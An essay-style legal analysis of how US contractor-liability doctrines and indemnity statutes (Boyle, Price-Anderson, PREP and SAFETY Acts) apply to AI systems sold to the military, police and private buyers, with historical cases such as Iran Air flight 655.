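Companies that sell to American police forces have a weaker claim to protection than military contractors. Boyle rests on the federal government's interest in its own purchases, so a company that sells facial recognition software to Detroit can't simply rely on it. Its defence depends on state law, which varies. A contractor's employees may also lack the qualified immunity that police officers have. The Supreme Court denied it to guards at a private prison in 1997, but in 2012 granted it to a lawyer whom a city had hired to help with one investigation.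 If liability does steer AI toward government uses, these doctrines steer it less toward local police than toward the Pentagon.

### What each claimant can still bring

Foreign victims still have some ways to sue after Cisco. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists state law, foreign law and federal statutes on torture, terrorism and human trafficking. The torture statute is little use against a company, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that it allows suits only against natural persons. EarthRights, a campaign group, points to two recent jury verdicts under foreign law. One was against the banana company Chiquita, over killings by a Colombian paramilitary group it had paid, and the other was against the bank BNP Paribas, over atrocities by the Sudanese government. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*, the two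 sides in Cisco are disputing whether the Falun Gong plaintiffs can continue with state tort claims.

The table covers injuries that involve an American company working for the federal government.

| Claimant | Claim against the United States | Claim against a supplier that followed valid orders or approved specifications | Claim against a supplier over something the government neither ordered nor authorised |
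|---|---|---|---|
| US soldier injured on duty | None, because of Feres; disability benefits only | Usually fails under Yearsley or Boyle | State tort claim, even if the injury happened in a war zone |
| US civilian injured at home | FTCA claim for negligence, unless an exception applies; compensation if the government took property | Usually fails under Yearsley or Boyle | State tort claim |
| Foreign civilian injured abroad | No FTCA claim; at most a voluntary payment | Usually fails under Yearsley or Boyle | State or foreign tort claim, if an American court has jurisdiction; no Alien Tort Statute claim for torture |

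## Do contractor defences fit machine-learning systems?

To use the defence in Boyle, a supplier must prove that federal officials approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product matched them, and that the supplier told officials about any dangers that it knew about and they didn't. The Supreme Court set those conditions in a case about a helicopter hatch, which was drawn before it was built. Older automated weapons also fit the conditions fairly well. Engineers wrote the rules for the Patriot missile defence system and could trace why an input produced an output, according to a paper on AI in warfare by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers of a machine-learning system choose the examples and the training method, but the system derives its rules from the examples, so nobody writes down the rule that separates a truck from a tank.

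Koesters and Lemons, lawyers at Baker Donelson, argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that AI suppliers will find all three conditions harder to meet. They are right about most commercial models, but some purpose-built military systems fit the defence better than they suggest, because a government can specify a good deal about a model without knowing what it will learn.

### Specifying a system that learns

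Agencies usually buy AI by describing what it should do, and courts have refused to treat that sort of description as precise. The closest precedent concerns firefighting foam. From 1969 to 2019 a Navy specification required foam makers to use a class of chemicals called fluorocarbon surfactants (Kanner, Gautam and colleagues, *PFAS and the Government Contractor Defense*, 2026). Some of these chemicals got into drinking water, and the manufacturers argued that they had only followed the specification. In September 2022 Judge Richard Gergel ruled that the specification was not reasonably precise. It did not name which surfactants to use, though chemists knew of more than a hundred when the Navy first issued it (Sive, Paget & Riesel, *PFAS Litigation Update*). Each company could devise its own "magic witch's brew", in a phrase from the ruling (quoted in Maron Marvel, *Federal Court Issues Critical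 Opinion in PFAS Multidistrict Litigation*). Gergel is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow him. But a contract for a model that identifies vehicles with 95% accuracy leaves the developer at least as much freedom as the foam makers had.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the New Orleans flooding is an even closer analogy for AI. In *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation*, Judge Smith (2010) found that the Army Corps of Engineers had required clean, debris-free soil for refilling the contractor's excavations but had not specified its composition. A Corps official admitted that he could not name everything in the hole. Similarly, few procurement officers could say what is in a commercial model's training data.

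A specification can include performance targets and still qualify for the defence if it also covers the design. The Ninth Circuit's *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011) arose from the crash of an Army Chinook helicopter in Afghanistan in February 2007, which killed eight servicemen. An investigation run mainly by the manufacturers suggested that an engine had taken in ice and water, and that an automatic relight system might have restarted it. The approved specifications stated that the engine had no such system, and the Army knew it could have had one. The Army's initial investigation had instead pointed to the engine's fuel-control computer. The court held that the Army had also approved precise specifications for the computer and protected the manufacturers, so software can qualify for the defence.

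For a machine-learning system, an army could specify the training images and their labels, the conditions of use, and the confidence score at which the system raises an alert. Under Smith's test, officials must have approved the feature the victim complains about but need not have considered the particular defect, so they would not have to foresee each error. In *Michael Determan v. the Boeing Company*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to the air-filtering system on an Osprey aircraft. The plaintiffs argued that the government should have approved the effects of reactive sand on the system, but the court held that approving the system itself was enough.

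The defence therefore depends a lot on how a judge describes the feature. Suppose a model fails in the desert because its training images included too few desert scenes. The developer has a good argument if the Army chose the images, even if nobody at the Army thought about deserts, but a weak one if the developer chose them itself.

### Is a commercial model a stock product?

In Hencely, Justice Thomas wrote that Boyle generally does not protect contractors who supply a stock product. Courts disagree about how much a product must differ from its commercial version to qualify for the defence, as described in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1246. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes for judges. In an asbestos case, the Ninth Circuit refused the defence for goods that commercial users could readily buy in substantially similar form. California's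 appeal courts allow it for a product made to military specifications for a military purpose, even if the manufacturer also sells some to civilians.

Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, was a mixture of two commercial weedkillers. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that a company selling an off-the-shelf product cannot use the defence, but it rejected the argument that Agent Orange was one, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Application of the Government Contractor Defense Affirmed in Agent Orange Cases* (2008). A company that sells an agency its ordinary chatbot would probably lose under all of these rulings.

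Customised models are harder to classify. Anthropic supplies models made for national security customers, and a developer in that position could argue that the customised version is military equipment. That argument may work if training that the government specified caused the error, but if the error came from the general model underneath, a plaintiff can reply that the government bought that part off the shelf. It may be impossible to trace a mistake to one stage of training, which hurts the supplier because it has to prove the defence.

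Military AI also tends to combine several companies' work. Microsoft designed a mixed-reality headset for the Army under a contract worth up to $21.88 billion, and in April 2025 the Army transferred the contract to Anduril, which now supplies the software. A 2022 audit found that the Army planned to judge the headset by whether soldiers accepted it but had not set a measure of acceptance. In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that anyone could have written precise specifications for the headset. She also asks who would be responsible if the hardware and software failed to work together. Each company would need evidence that officials approved the feature it was being sued over.

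### Conformity, error rates and updates

Courts usually treat a failure to conform as a manufacturing defect, meaning the delivered item differs from its design. In Getz, the court accepted the government's certification, which followed careful scrutiny, as proof of conformity. Under that approach, software conforms easily because every copy of an approved model is identical.

When a contract sets an accuracy target, whether a model conforms depends on its overall error rate. Suppose the contract allows a model to mislabel 2% of vehicles, and it labels 10,000 in service. It can make 200 mistakes and still meet the specification, even if one of them kills somebody. If it makes 300, the developer would probably lose the defence. A victim would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, which would be difficult using the error rate alone, since a conforming model could have made 200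 mistakes.

Where a model is tested matters as much as the accuracy percentage it must reach. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Germany or Russia. A model can meet its target on the agreed test images and still be much less accurate in a war.

Updates create a further problem because the version the government approved may no longer be running. In Determan, the court ignored the plaintiffs' evidence of poor test results for a different version of the filter (opinion on FindLaw). By the same reasoning, a developer should not be able to use the certification of one model to defend the next. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) notes that frequent over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records of military software up to date.

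A customer's knowledge of a defect can sometimes make up for missing approval. In Lewis v. Babcock (1993), the government had bought replacement parts after learning of a design defect, and Judge Jon Newman held that the defence applied even if officials had not known of the defect when they approved the design. A developer could argue that an agency has done the same if it renews its subscription after learning how a model fails. The argument would be weaker if the agency had no practical way to switch.

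### What counts as a warning

AI developers often know more than their customers about how their models fail, because they test the models before release and see how other customers use them. Under Boyle, a supplier that withholds such knowledge loses the defence. In the foam litigation, Gergel refused to grant 3M the defence before trial, finding that the company had "knowingly withheld highly material information from the government" (quoted in Reorg, 2022).

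Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He added that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the department, formerly the Department of Defense, to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Crootof reads the statement as a contractor telling its customer that a product is unfit for a purpose, and finds it credible because contractors normally have strong reasons to exaggerate what their products can do.

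If the department had put Claude in such a weapon anyway, it could hardly have claimed that nobody had warned it. But the statement doesn't specify what kinds of mistake the models make, how often, or in what conditions. It also doesn't cover systems such as Maven, in which Claude suggests targets and officers decide whether to attack them. An official deciding how many staff should check Maven's suggestions would need error rates for that task. A plaintiff could also use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. That would help in an ordinary negligence case if the company had supplied the model for the use it warned about and the other conditions of Boyle were not met.

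The Judicial Council of California quotes a decision requiring contractors to disclose relevant known dangers that are "substantial enough", unless the government already knows about them. A developer with internal results for bad weather or unfamiliar terrain would be wise to share them, as a general notice that AI makes mistakes would give much less protection.

The False Claims Act gives suppliers another reason to be candid. Under it, the government can recover money from contractors that lie to it to get paid, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. Koesters and Lemons expect such suits over claims about a model's accuracy and how often it invents facts. A company that exaggerates a model's reliability to win a contract could owe the government money even if no injured person manages to sue.

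### Does permission for "all lawful purposes" authorise an error?

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI published part of its contract to supply AI for classified military work (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The contract lets the Department of War use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The contract also cites a 2023 directive that requires testing of AI in such weapons.

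Suppose an officer lawfully uses the model to summarise intelligence reports, the model describes a clinic as a barracks, and a missile hits the clinic. It probably wouldn't help OpenAI to point out that the department was entitled to use the model in this way, because the clause records what OpenAI allows its customer to do. Under Boyle, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated it in Hencely, the defence depends on whether the government directed the supplier to do "the very thing" the victim complains about. The Army had allowed Fluor to employ the Bagram bomber, but that did not authorise Fluor to leave him unsupervised. Similarly, a government that has permission to use a model for intelligence work has not thereby directed the developer to build one that confuses clinics with barracks. The word "lawful" does not settle the matter either, since an accidental strike can be lawful and still result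 from careless design.

OpenAI believes the contract fixes today's standards for autonomous weapons even if the law or department policy changes. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that "lawful" in the contract means lawful at the time of use. It relies partly on a 1996 Supreme Court case, which held that contracts requiring savings banks to comply with applicable law covered later laws too. This reading is more natural, but on either reading the clause does not specify any feature of the model.

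The reference to testing is more useful to OpenAI. Howard and Versweyveld think it describes the directive without adding a contractual duty. But if the department tested a particular version in realistic conditions and discussed the results with OpenAI, the company would have some of the evidence that protected the Chinook's manufacturers.

OpenAI also keeps full discretion over its safety systems, including classifiers that detect forbidden uses, which it runs and updates itself. The company presents this control as protection against misuse, and it may well be, but it would also help a plaintiff in court. According to Smith, precise specifications mean that the government makes all the critical design choices, so OpenAI could hardly attribute to the government a safeguard that OpenAI controlled. The unpublished parts of the contract could contain detailed specifications for other features.

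### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer sells the same image-recognition model to a carmaker, a city police department and the US Army. In each case, the model mislabels a flatbed truck carrying steel pipes.

| Use | What happens | Who can sue the developer | Facts that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer car | The car fails to brake and hits the truck | The truck driver and the people in the car | Whether a safer design was practical; what the developer told the carmaker |
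| Police camera | Officers take the truck for a stolen one and injure its driver | The driver | Whether the officers checked the number plate; the error rate the developer disclosed |
| Military targeting abroad | The system labels the truck a missile launcher, and a strike kills the driver and wounds an American soldier | The soldier; the driver's family, if an American court has jurisdiction | Who chose the training images and alert level; whether the Army tested that version; what the developer disclosed |

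The developer has no contractor defence in the car case. In the police case it can't simply rely on Boyle, because the federal government didn't buy the camera. Its best argument is that the officers caused the injury by using force without checking the plate. The driver may not sue the developer, since the officers and possibly the city are easier to sue. Robert Williams, for instance, sued over his arrest in Detroit but left out the software's maker.

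In the military case, the outcome could depend on the model's confidence score. Suppose the Army studied the test results and set the system to flag anything scoring above 60%, because a 90% threshold would have missed too many real launchers. If the truck scored 70%, the system flagged it only because the Army chose the lower threshold. The claim then challenges a government decision, and Boyle should protect a developer that disclosed what it knew. If the truck scored 97%, the system would have flagged it at either threshold. The claim is then about what the model learned, and the developer needs to show that the Army specified the relevant part of the training.

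The score would be in the system's logs, which might be secret. In his Hencely dissent, Justice Alito warned that Fluor's requests for sensitive documents could lead the government to invoke the state secrets privilege, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. Courts sometimes dismiss a case if secrecy prevents the defendant from proving a valid defence. Secrecy could therefore protect the developer even if nobody establishes whether it met the conditions in Boyle.

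### How exposed are AI contractors?

In an article published the day after Hencely, Crootof wrote that military contractors are "indemnified from product liability" and that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. She seems to mean that contractors rarely have to pay, not that anyone has promised to pay on their behalf. That is a fair description for a custom weapon whose design the Army examined closely, and it is close to the truth for many foreign victims of AI targeting, who may lack evidence, money and a court that will hear them. But it goes too far as a statement about every military product, because a commercial AI model could be a stock product and could also fail in a way that no specification addressed.

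Koesters and Lemons describe the legal tests more accurately, but a company that doesn't qualify for a defence can still win the lawsuit, because the injured person must prove causation and either a defect or carelessness. Koesters and Lemons also warned AI suppliers about liability under the Alien Tort Statute, citing the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 decision to uphold the verdict against CACI over Abu Ghraib. That warning is out of date, because the same court reversed the judgment in August, after the Supreme Court's ruling in Cisco. Their law firm, like others, also has a commercial reason to tell companies that a new market is legally dangerous.

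After Hencely, a company selling a general model to the military should expect fewer legal defences than Crootof suggests, and fewer successful suits than Koesters and Lemons's list of legal difficulties implies. The number of suits matters more for the steering claim because companies respond to what they expect to pay, which could be little even if Boyle does not apply.

### Does detailed approval make AI safer?

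The doctrine rewards companies for obtaining detailed approval. Under Getz, that approval must come from a real exchange between the contractor and the government, not a rubber stamp. After Hencely, Robert Wagman, a lawyer at Bracewell, advised contractors that take a shortcut to make sure they can prove the government told them to take it (Bracewell, 2026). He also thinks the decision "does not change anything", because contractors can still claim protection in some cases (Bracewell, 2026).

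This reward favours systems designed with the government over general models sold to everybody. If Boyle draws AI investment toward the state, it will probably do so mainly for purpose-built products such as targeting software, which also depend most on state customers for their funding.

Approval could make such systems safer. A developer seeking protection would have to show officials its test results, and officials could refuse to buy a model that had never seen the terrain where they meant to use it. But officials need access and expertise, and the Lieber Institute notes that proprietary algorithms limit how thoroughly the government can examine military software. The supplier of an approved model also has less reason to improve it. A supplier that installs a better version without a new review could lose the defence, so once it has reported the flaw, leaving the old version in place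 is legally safer. An agency could reduce this problem by reviewing important fixes quickly and keeping a record of each version.

Officials may accept a danger even after a thorough review. Army engineers examined the design analyses and test plans for the Chinook's engine and attended several formal design meetings. They knew about automatic relight systems and decided to do without one.

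## What protection do statutes and indemnity contracts add?

A supplier that relies on Boyle learns whether it is protected only after somebody sues it. Congress has also passed laws that let a company know before selling anything whether it is protected. Some provide for an indemnity, while others limit or abolish the victim's claim.

### Public Law 85-804

Federal officials can't normally promise to pay whatever a contractor might later owe, because the Anti-Deficiency Act stops them committing money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, is the broadest exception. It lets the president exempt agencies from that restriction when doing so would help national defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have read that term broadly enough to cover work by the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior.

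A contractor applies for indemnity to the agency buying from it, and describes the danger and the insurance it can get. If a senior official agrees, the contract defines which risks count as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and taxpayers cover losses from those risks that insurance doesn't, with no fixed limit. An injured person keeps the same claim and has a better chance of collecting. The indemnity covers ordinary carelessness, but not harm that the contractor's senior managers caused through wilful misconduct. A separate statute lets the armed forces make similar promises in research and development contracts, including to pay the reasonable cost of fighting or settling a lawsuit.

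A company without a written promise to indemnify it may get nothing. Two makers of Agent Orange asked the United States to reimburse them after they settled with veterans, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996.

Indemnity agreements can draw opposition in Congress once people learn what they cover. When National Guard members sued KBR for exposing them to toxic chemicals in Iraq, the company asserted that its indemnity would cover any liability for negligence and even fraud. That prompted some members of Congress to introduce bills limiting such agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

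No public record shows that an AI developer has obtained or requested indemnity under Public Law 85-804. This is weak evidence that none has, because agencies rarely publish indemnity clauses and much military AI work is classified. The nearest precedent may be the Army's 1998 indemnity for the maker of its anthrax vaccine, which covered the risk that some soldiers would react badly to the vaccine and that it would fail to protect others. An AI model with a known error rate also fails in a predictable share of cases. But an official would still have to class those failures as unusually hazardous, which is easier for a model that picks missile targets than for one that sorts invoices.

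David Panzer, a lawyer who represents contractors, told Bloomberg Law that they may want to negotiate for indemnity after Hencely. He said those without immunity, insurance or indemnity will have to charge the government more, as Scalia predicted in Boyle. There is less evidence that these contractors would turn down work than there is for companies in nuclear power or vaccines, because contractors mostly ask for indemnity in private.

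### The Price-Anderson Act

In the mid-1950s, insurers would cover a nuclear power plant for up to about $60 million, while a government study put the property damage from the worst accident it considered at $7 billion. Companies told Congress that they would leave the industry unless it limited their liability. Congress did so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which was meant to last ten years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Act aimed to remove a barrier to private companies and to make sure that victims could collect compensation. Congress has extended the Act several times. The latest extension, in 2024, lets the government cover newly licensed reactors until the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

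The operator of a power reactor gets protection with its licence and doesn't have to apply separately. The operator buys $500 million of insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 94 covered reactors share the excess, up to $158 million for each reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the insurance and shared payments can total about $16.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

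Below the cap, victims are fairly well protected. The insurance covers the reactor's designers and suppliers as well as its operator, so there is no dispute over which of them can afford to pay. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up certain defences, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the insurance covers evacuees' living expenses. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Victims can still rely on state tort law. Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Court left in place a ruling that lets plaintiffs bring state claims over alleged radioactive contamination near St Louis.

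Companies that do nuclear work for the Department of Energy, including work on weapons, get better terms than civilian reactor operators. The department must indemnify them, as *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains, and they pay nothing into the reactor operators' pool. Taxpayers could owe up to $16.6 billion per incident, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Cotter Corp., N.S.L* (2026). This is a clear case of American law favouring state uses of a technology over civilian ones. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping the indemnity broad and mandatory and extending it to some work abroad.

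A contractor's indemnity may even cover a company that later buys its product for private business. Cotter Corporation bought uranium-bearing material, originally produced by another company for the atomic weapons programme, to extract uranium for resale. The government had sold the material "as is" years after it was produced, and it passed through two other companies before reaching Cotter. People later sued Cotter for allegedly mishandling it. The lawsuits cost Cotter $15 million, and it asked the government to pay under the original producer's indemnity. A federal appeals court let Cotter's suit against the government go ahead. The Justice Department called that reading of the statute "unprecedented and untenable", but the Supreme Court declined to review it in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026).

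Critics have called Price-Anderson a subsidy almost since it passed. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) says the Act underpins all civilian nuclear power in the United States. If operators never have to pay for the worst accidents, the price of their electricity leaves out part of its cost, and other sources of power lose business they should have won. The American Nuclear Society replies that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. That is true so far, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the subsidy is for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

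The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of its power. Such a small benefit supports the view that the industry never needed the shield, but the companies were worried about the worst case, not the average. A small chance of a bill larger than all its assets may stop a utility's directors or lenders from approving a plant, even though the utility could budget for $600,000 a year.

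The courts have examined this question once. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted a trial judge's finding that Duke Power would probably not have completed two new plants without the Act. This finding is less helpful than it seems, because the plants' opponents had argued for it and needed it to have standing to challenge the Act.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and President Gerald Ford soon proposed vaccinating the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the programme. A court had recently held a company liable for failing to warn a child's parents about the risks of a polio vaccine, which gave the insurers reason to worry. The manufacturers produced swine flu vaccine in bulk but would not release it without protection from liability. Some members of Congress suspected that the companies were using the deadline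 as leverage, but Congress granted the protection in August.

The protection was automatic for participating companies. Injured people kept most of their claim but had to bring it against the United States instead of the manufacturer, under FTCA procedures. They could rely on strict liability, which the FTCA normally forbids, if state law allowed it. The government paid, and it could recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

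More than 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out more than $90 million, or roughly $2 for each person vaccinated. A manufacturer could have added $2 to the price if it had known the figure in advance, but it couldn't have known, and the insurers declined to take on that uncertainty.

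Vaccinations began only after Congress had acted, so this is the best documented case of a liability shield getting a product to the public. The vaccine turned out to be unnecessary.

### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 is much harder on victims. The health secretary issues a declaration that names a threat and the products to be used against it. Everyone who makes, distributes or administers those products then becomes immune from almost all claims for injuries the products cause, without having to apply. Plaintiffs can sue only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and they must prove it by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court in Washington.

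Other victims can apply to a federal compensation fund, normally within a year. The fund, which taxpayers finance, pays medical bills, part of lost earnings and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering. By mid-2024 people had filed more than 13,000 claims over Covid products. The fund had found fewer than 100 of them eligible, but had not yet decided most of the claims. Senator Edward Kennedy had attacked the bill as a giveaway to the drug industry.

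American companies developed and delivered Covid vaccines within a year under this Act, but the government also paid for trials and ordered doses in advance, so their speed doesn't show how much the immunity mattered. India offers a better comparison, because Pfizer and the Serum Institute of India both asked for indemnity there and neither got it. Pfizer never sold its vaccine in the country, while the Serum Institute supplied the AstraZeneca vaccine anyway. The Indian regulator had also asked Pfizer for a local trial, so liability wasn't the only obstacle. Still, a multinational with plenty of other customers could give up Indian sales more easily than a domestic manufacturer that depended on them. In the European Union, governments indemnified vaccine makers for some of their liabilities, and patients kept their right to sue.

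The PREP Act can cover AI. In March 2021 the Food and Drug Administration gave emergency authorisation to a Tiger Tech armband that used machine learning to look for signs of Covid infection. Devices with such authorisation are protected products under the Act when a declaration covers them. A hospital, school or airport could use such a device with the same protection.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act in 2002, after security companies argued that one successful attack could bankrupt them. The Act is meant to ensure that the threat of liability does not deter companies from selling technologies that could save lives, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected an amendment that would have left victims' claims intact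 and indemnified sellers instead.

The seller applies to the department and submits evidence that its product works. Designation, one of two main levels of approval, caps the seller's liability after an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also bars punitive damages and sends every claim to federal court. Victims can sue only the seller, so its customers and suppliers are protected too. The department cannot require more insurance than the seller can buy without distorting the price of its product, so insurers' new exclusions for AI could lower the cap.

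Certification adds a presumption that the seller qualifies for the government contractor defence. A victim can overcome this presumption only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct in giving information to the department. A certified seller doesn't have to show that officials approved precise specifications, which is the main difficulty that suppliers of machine-learning systems face under Boyle. The presumption applies even if no government bought the product.

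Suppose an accident or attack causes $300 million of harm and the victims can prove their claims. The company at fault has $50 million of insurance and enough money to pay the rest. The power reactor is the exception, with its usual $500 million of insurance.

| Scheme | Victims receive | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | Insurer $50 million, company $250 million |
| Public Law 85-804 | $300 million | Insurer $50 million, taxpayers $250 million |
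| Price-Anderson, power reactor | $300 million | The reactor's insurers |
| SAFETY Act designation | $50 million | Insurer |
| SAFETY Act certification, if the presumption holds | Nothing from the seller | Nobody |
| PREP Act | Limited benefits from the fund | Taxpayers |

Under every scheme in the table, the company pays nothing except premiums, so any of them could make a risky product more attractive to sell. Only the SAFETY Act leaves most of the loss with the victims and provides no public fund to compensate them.

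The SAFETY Act's protections apply only if the homeland security secretary finds that an act of terrorism has occurred. In October 2017 a gunman in MGM's Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival, killing 58 people that night. MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims in 2018, asking courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because the company guarding the festival held certification. The secretary had made no finding of terrorism. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle, so no court decided whether a hotel could use its security contractor's liability shield in this way.

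### AI products with SAFETY Act approval

At least nine AI products have received approval from the Department of Homeland Security, and the department's own descriptions mention AI for five of them. Two of the five are listed in the department's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. They have a trial designation, which normally lasts no more than 36 months and protects the seller only for acts during that period. The other three have full approvals and are listed in the department's *Approved Technologies*.

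| Product | What it does | Approval | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC Watch | Looks for faces and firearms in customers' video | Trial | June 2029 |
| VOLT AI | Monitors live video and flags events for a person to review | Trial | July 2028 |
| Omnilert Gun Detect | Looks for firearms in surveillance footage | Full | March 2030 |
| Qylur Entry Experience Solution | Scans bags for weapons and explosives | Full | September 2027 |
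| BioFlyte aerosol identifier | Tests air samples for biological and chemical threats | Full | August 2030 |

The Department of Homeland Security says that Qylur's detection software is specific to each venue and that BioFlyte's machines combine AI with robotics.

The other four count as AI because their makers or the trade press describe them that way. Evolv has approval for two of them, a walk-through scanner called Express and a bag scanner called eXpedite. The Department of Homeland Security calls Express a metal detector, while Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026) describes eXpedite as "AI-powered". The other two are a weapons-detection gateway, described in Xtract One's *We are DHS SAFETY Act Designated*, and ZeroEyes' gun-detection software, covered in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*.

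These are a small fraction of the total. The department approved more than 1,000 technologies in the programme's first 15 years, HSToday reports, and another 75 in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. Many were not new. Recent approvals include sniffer dogs, security guards and a steel fence, all of which companies sold long before 2002. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how many products exist because of the Act. The Act may have mattered more for new detection systems, whose makers had no track record to show an insurer.

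Approval does not guarantee that a product works well. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating what Express could do in schools. A student in Utica, New York, had carried a knife past one of the scanners in 2022 and stabbed another student. Evolv settled with the commission.

The Act does little to protect Evolv in a case like that, because a fight between two pupils is not terrorism. It doesn't cover false alarms either. In October 2025 Omnilert's software mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun outside a high school near Baltimore, and police handcuffed him. Omnilert's designation under the Act would not help it if he sued. False alarms that send armed police after innocent people are the ordinary risk of a gun detector, yet ZeroEyes told customers that its trial designation enabled "risk-free deployments".

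### A shield for private buyers too

A company can benefit from the SAFETY Act without having a government customer. The Department of Homeland Security has approved the National Basketball Association's arena security standards and the software Western Union uses to look for terrorist financing in its own transfers. Owners of office towers in New York also hold approvals, and the department approved the Dallas Cowboys' stadium in May 2026. ROC (2026) advertises ROC Watch's protection under the Act to schools and operators of critical infrastructure as well as government agencies.

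The SAFETY Act fits the steering claim badly, because a developer gets the same protection whether it sells a gun detector to a police department or a shopping centre. The Act therefore gives it no reason to prefer the police. But the Act does favour one kind of application over others. A company whose image-recognition model can spot either weapons or tumours can seek protection only for weapon detection. If this shifts investment, it is toward surveillance and screening, some of which the state buys.

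Approval can also bring in customers for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In 2024 Kansas legislators set aside up to $5 million for schools to add AI gun detection to their cameras, subject to the governor's approval. Lieb and Hanna (2024) report that the software had to be patented, already in use in at least 30 states and designated as anti-terrorism technology. To qualify, a vendor would have wanted the designation even if it never expected to be sued.

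## What happened when earlier military technology injured people?

Most makers of military equipment have had no statute like the Price-Anderson Act to protect them, so judges decided whether they had to pay when their products hurt people. The makers of a missile and an air-defence system paid nothing, while 3M agreed to pay more than $10 billion over chemicals used in firefighting foam.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

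On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airlines shared with the Iranian military. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system that combines radar, displays and missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

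The ship's Aegis system had tracked the plane correctly. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), a crew member kept reporting that the airliner was descending toward the ship when it was climbing, although his own console would have shown its true altitude. The crew had already labelled it an F-14 after picking up an identification signal that Iranian fighters used. That signal may have come from a military plane on the ground, because an operator had to adjust the range setting on the ship's equipment by hand to follow a moving aircraft.

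Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". He also recommended changing its displays so that a captain could see at once whether a plane was climbing and pick out crucial information. A plaintiff's lawyer might call that recommendation evidence of a design defect.

Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and several companies that had helped build Aegis over its design. In the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), Judge Stephen Reinhardt held that the combatant activities exception blocked both claims. He reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to people the armed forces fire on in combat, and that making the manufacturers pay would create such a duty. The companies therefore did not have to meet *Boyle*'s requirement of showing that the Navy had approved precise specifications.

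Reinhardt's reasoning is weakest where he extends it from enemy forces to airline passengers. He wrote that Aegis was not meant to protect enemy forces or people associated with them. He applied this to the passengers because their plane had left a shared airport, flown near the fighting and failed to identify itself, but the passengers controlled none of those things.

In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), Judge Wallace Tashima of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had already rejected a similar suit by the families of four passengers against the United States and 12 contractors. He thought the Constitution left the conduct of a battle to the president and the Navy. Reinhardt disagreed and held that courts could hear such claims, so the families in *Koohi* lost because of the law Congress had written.

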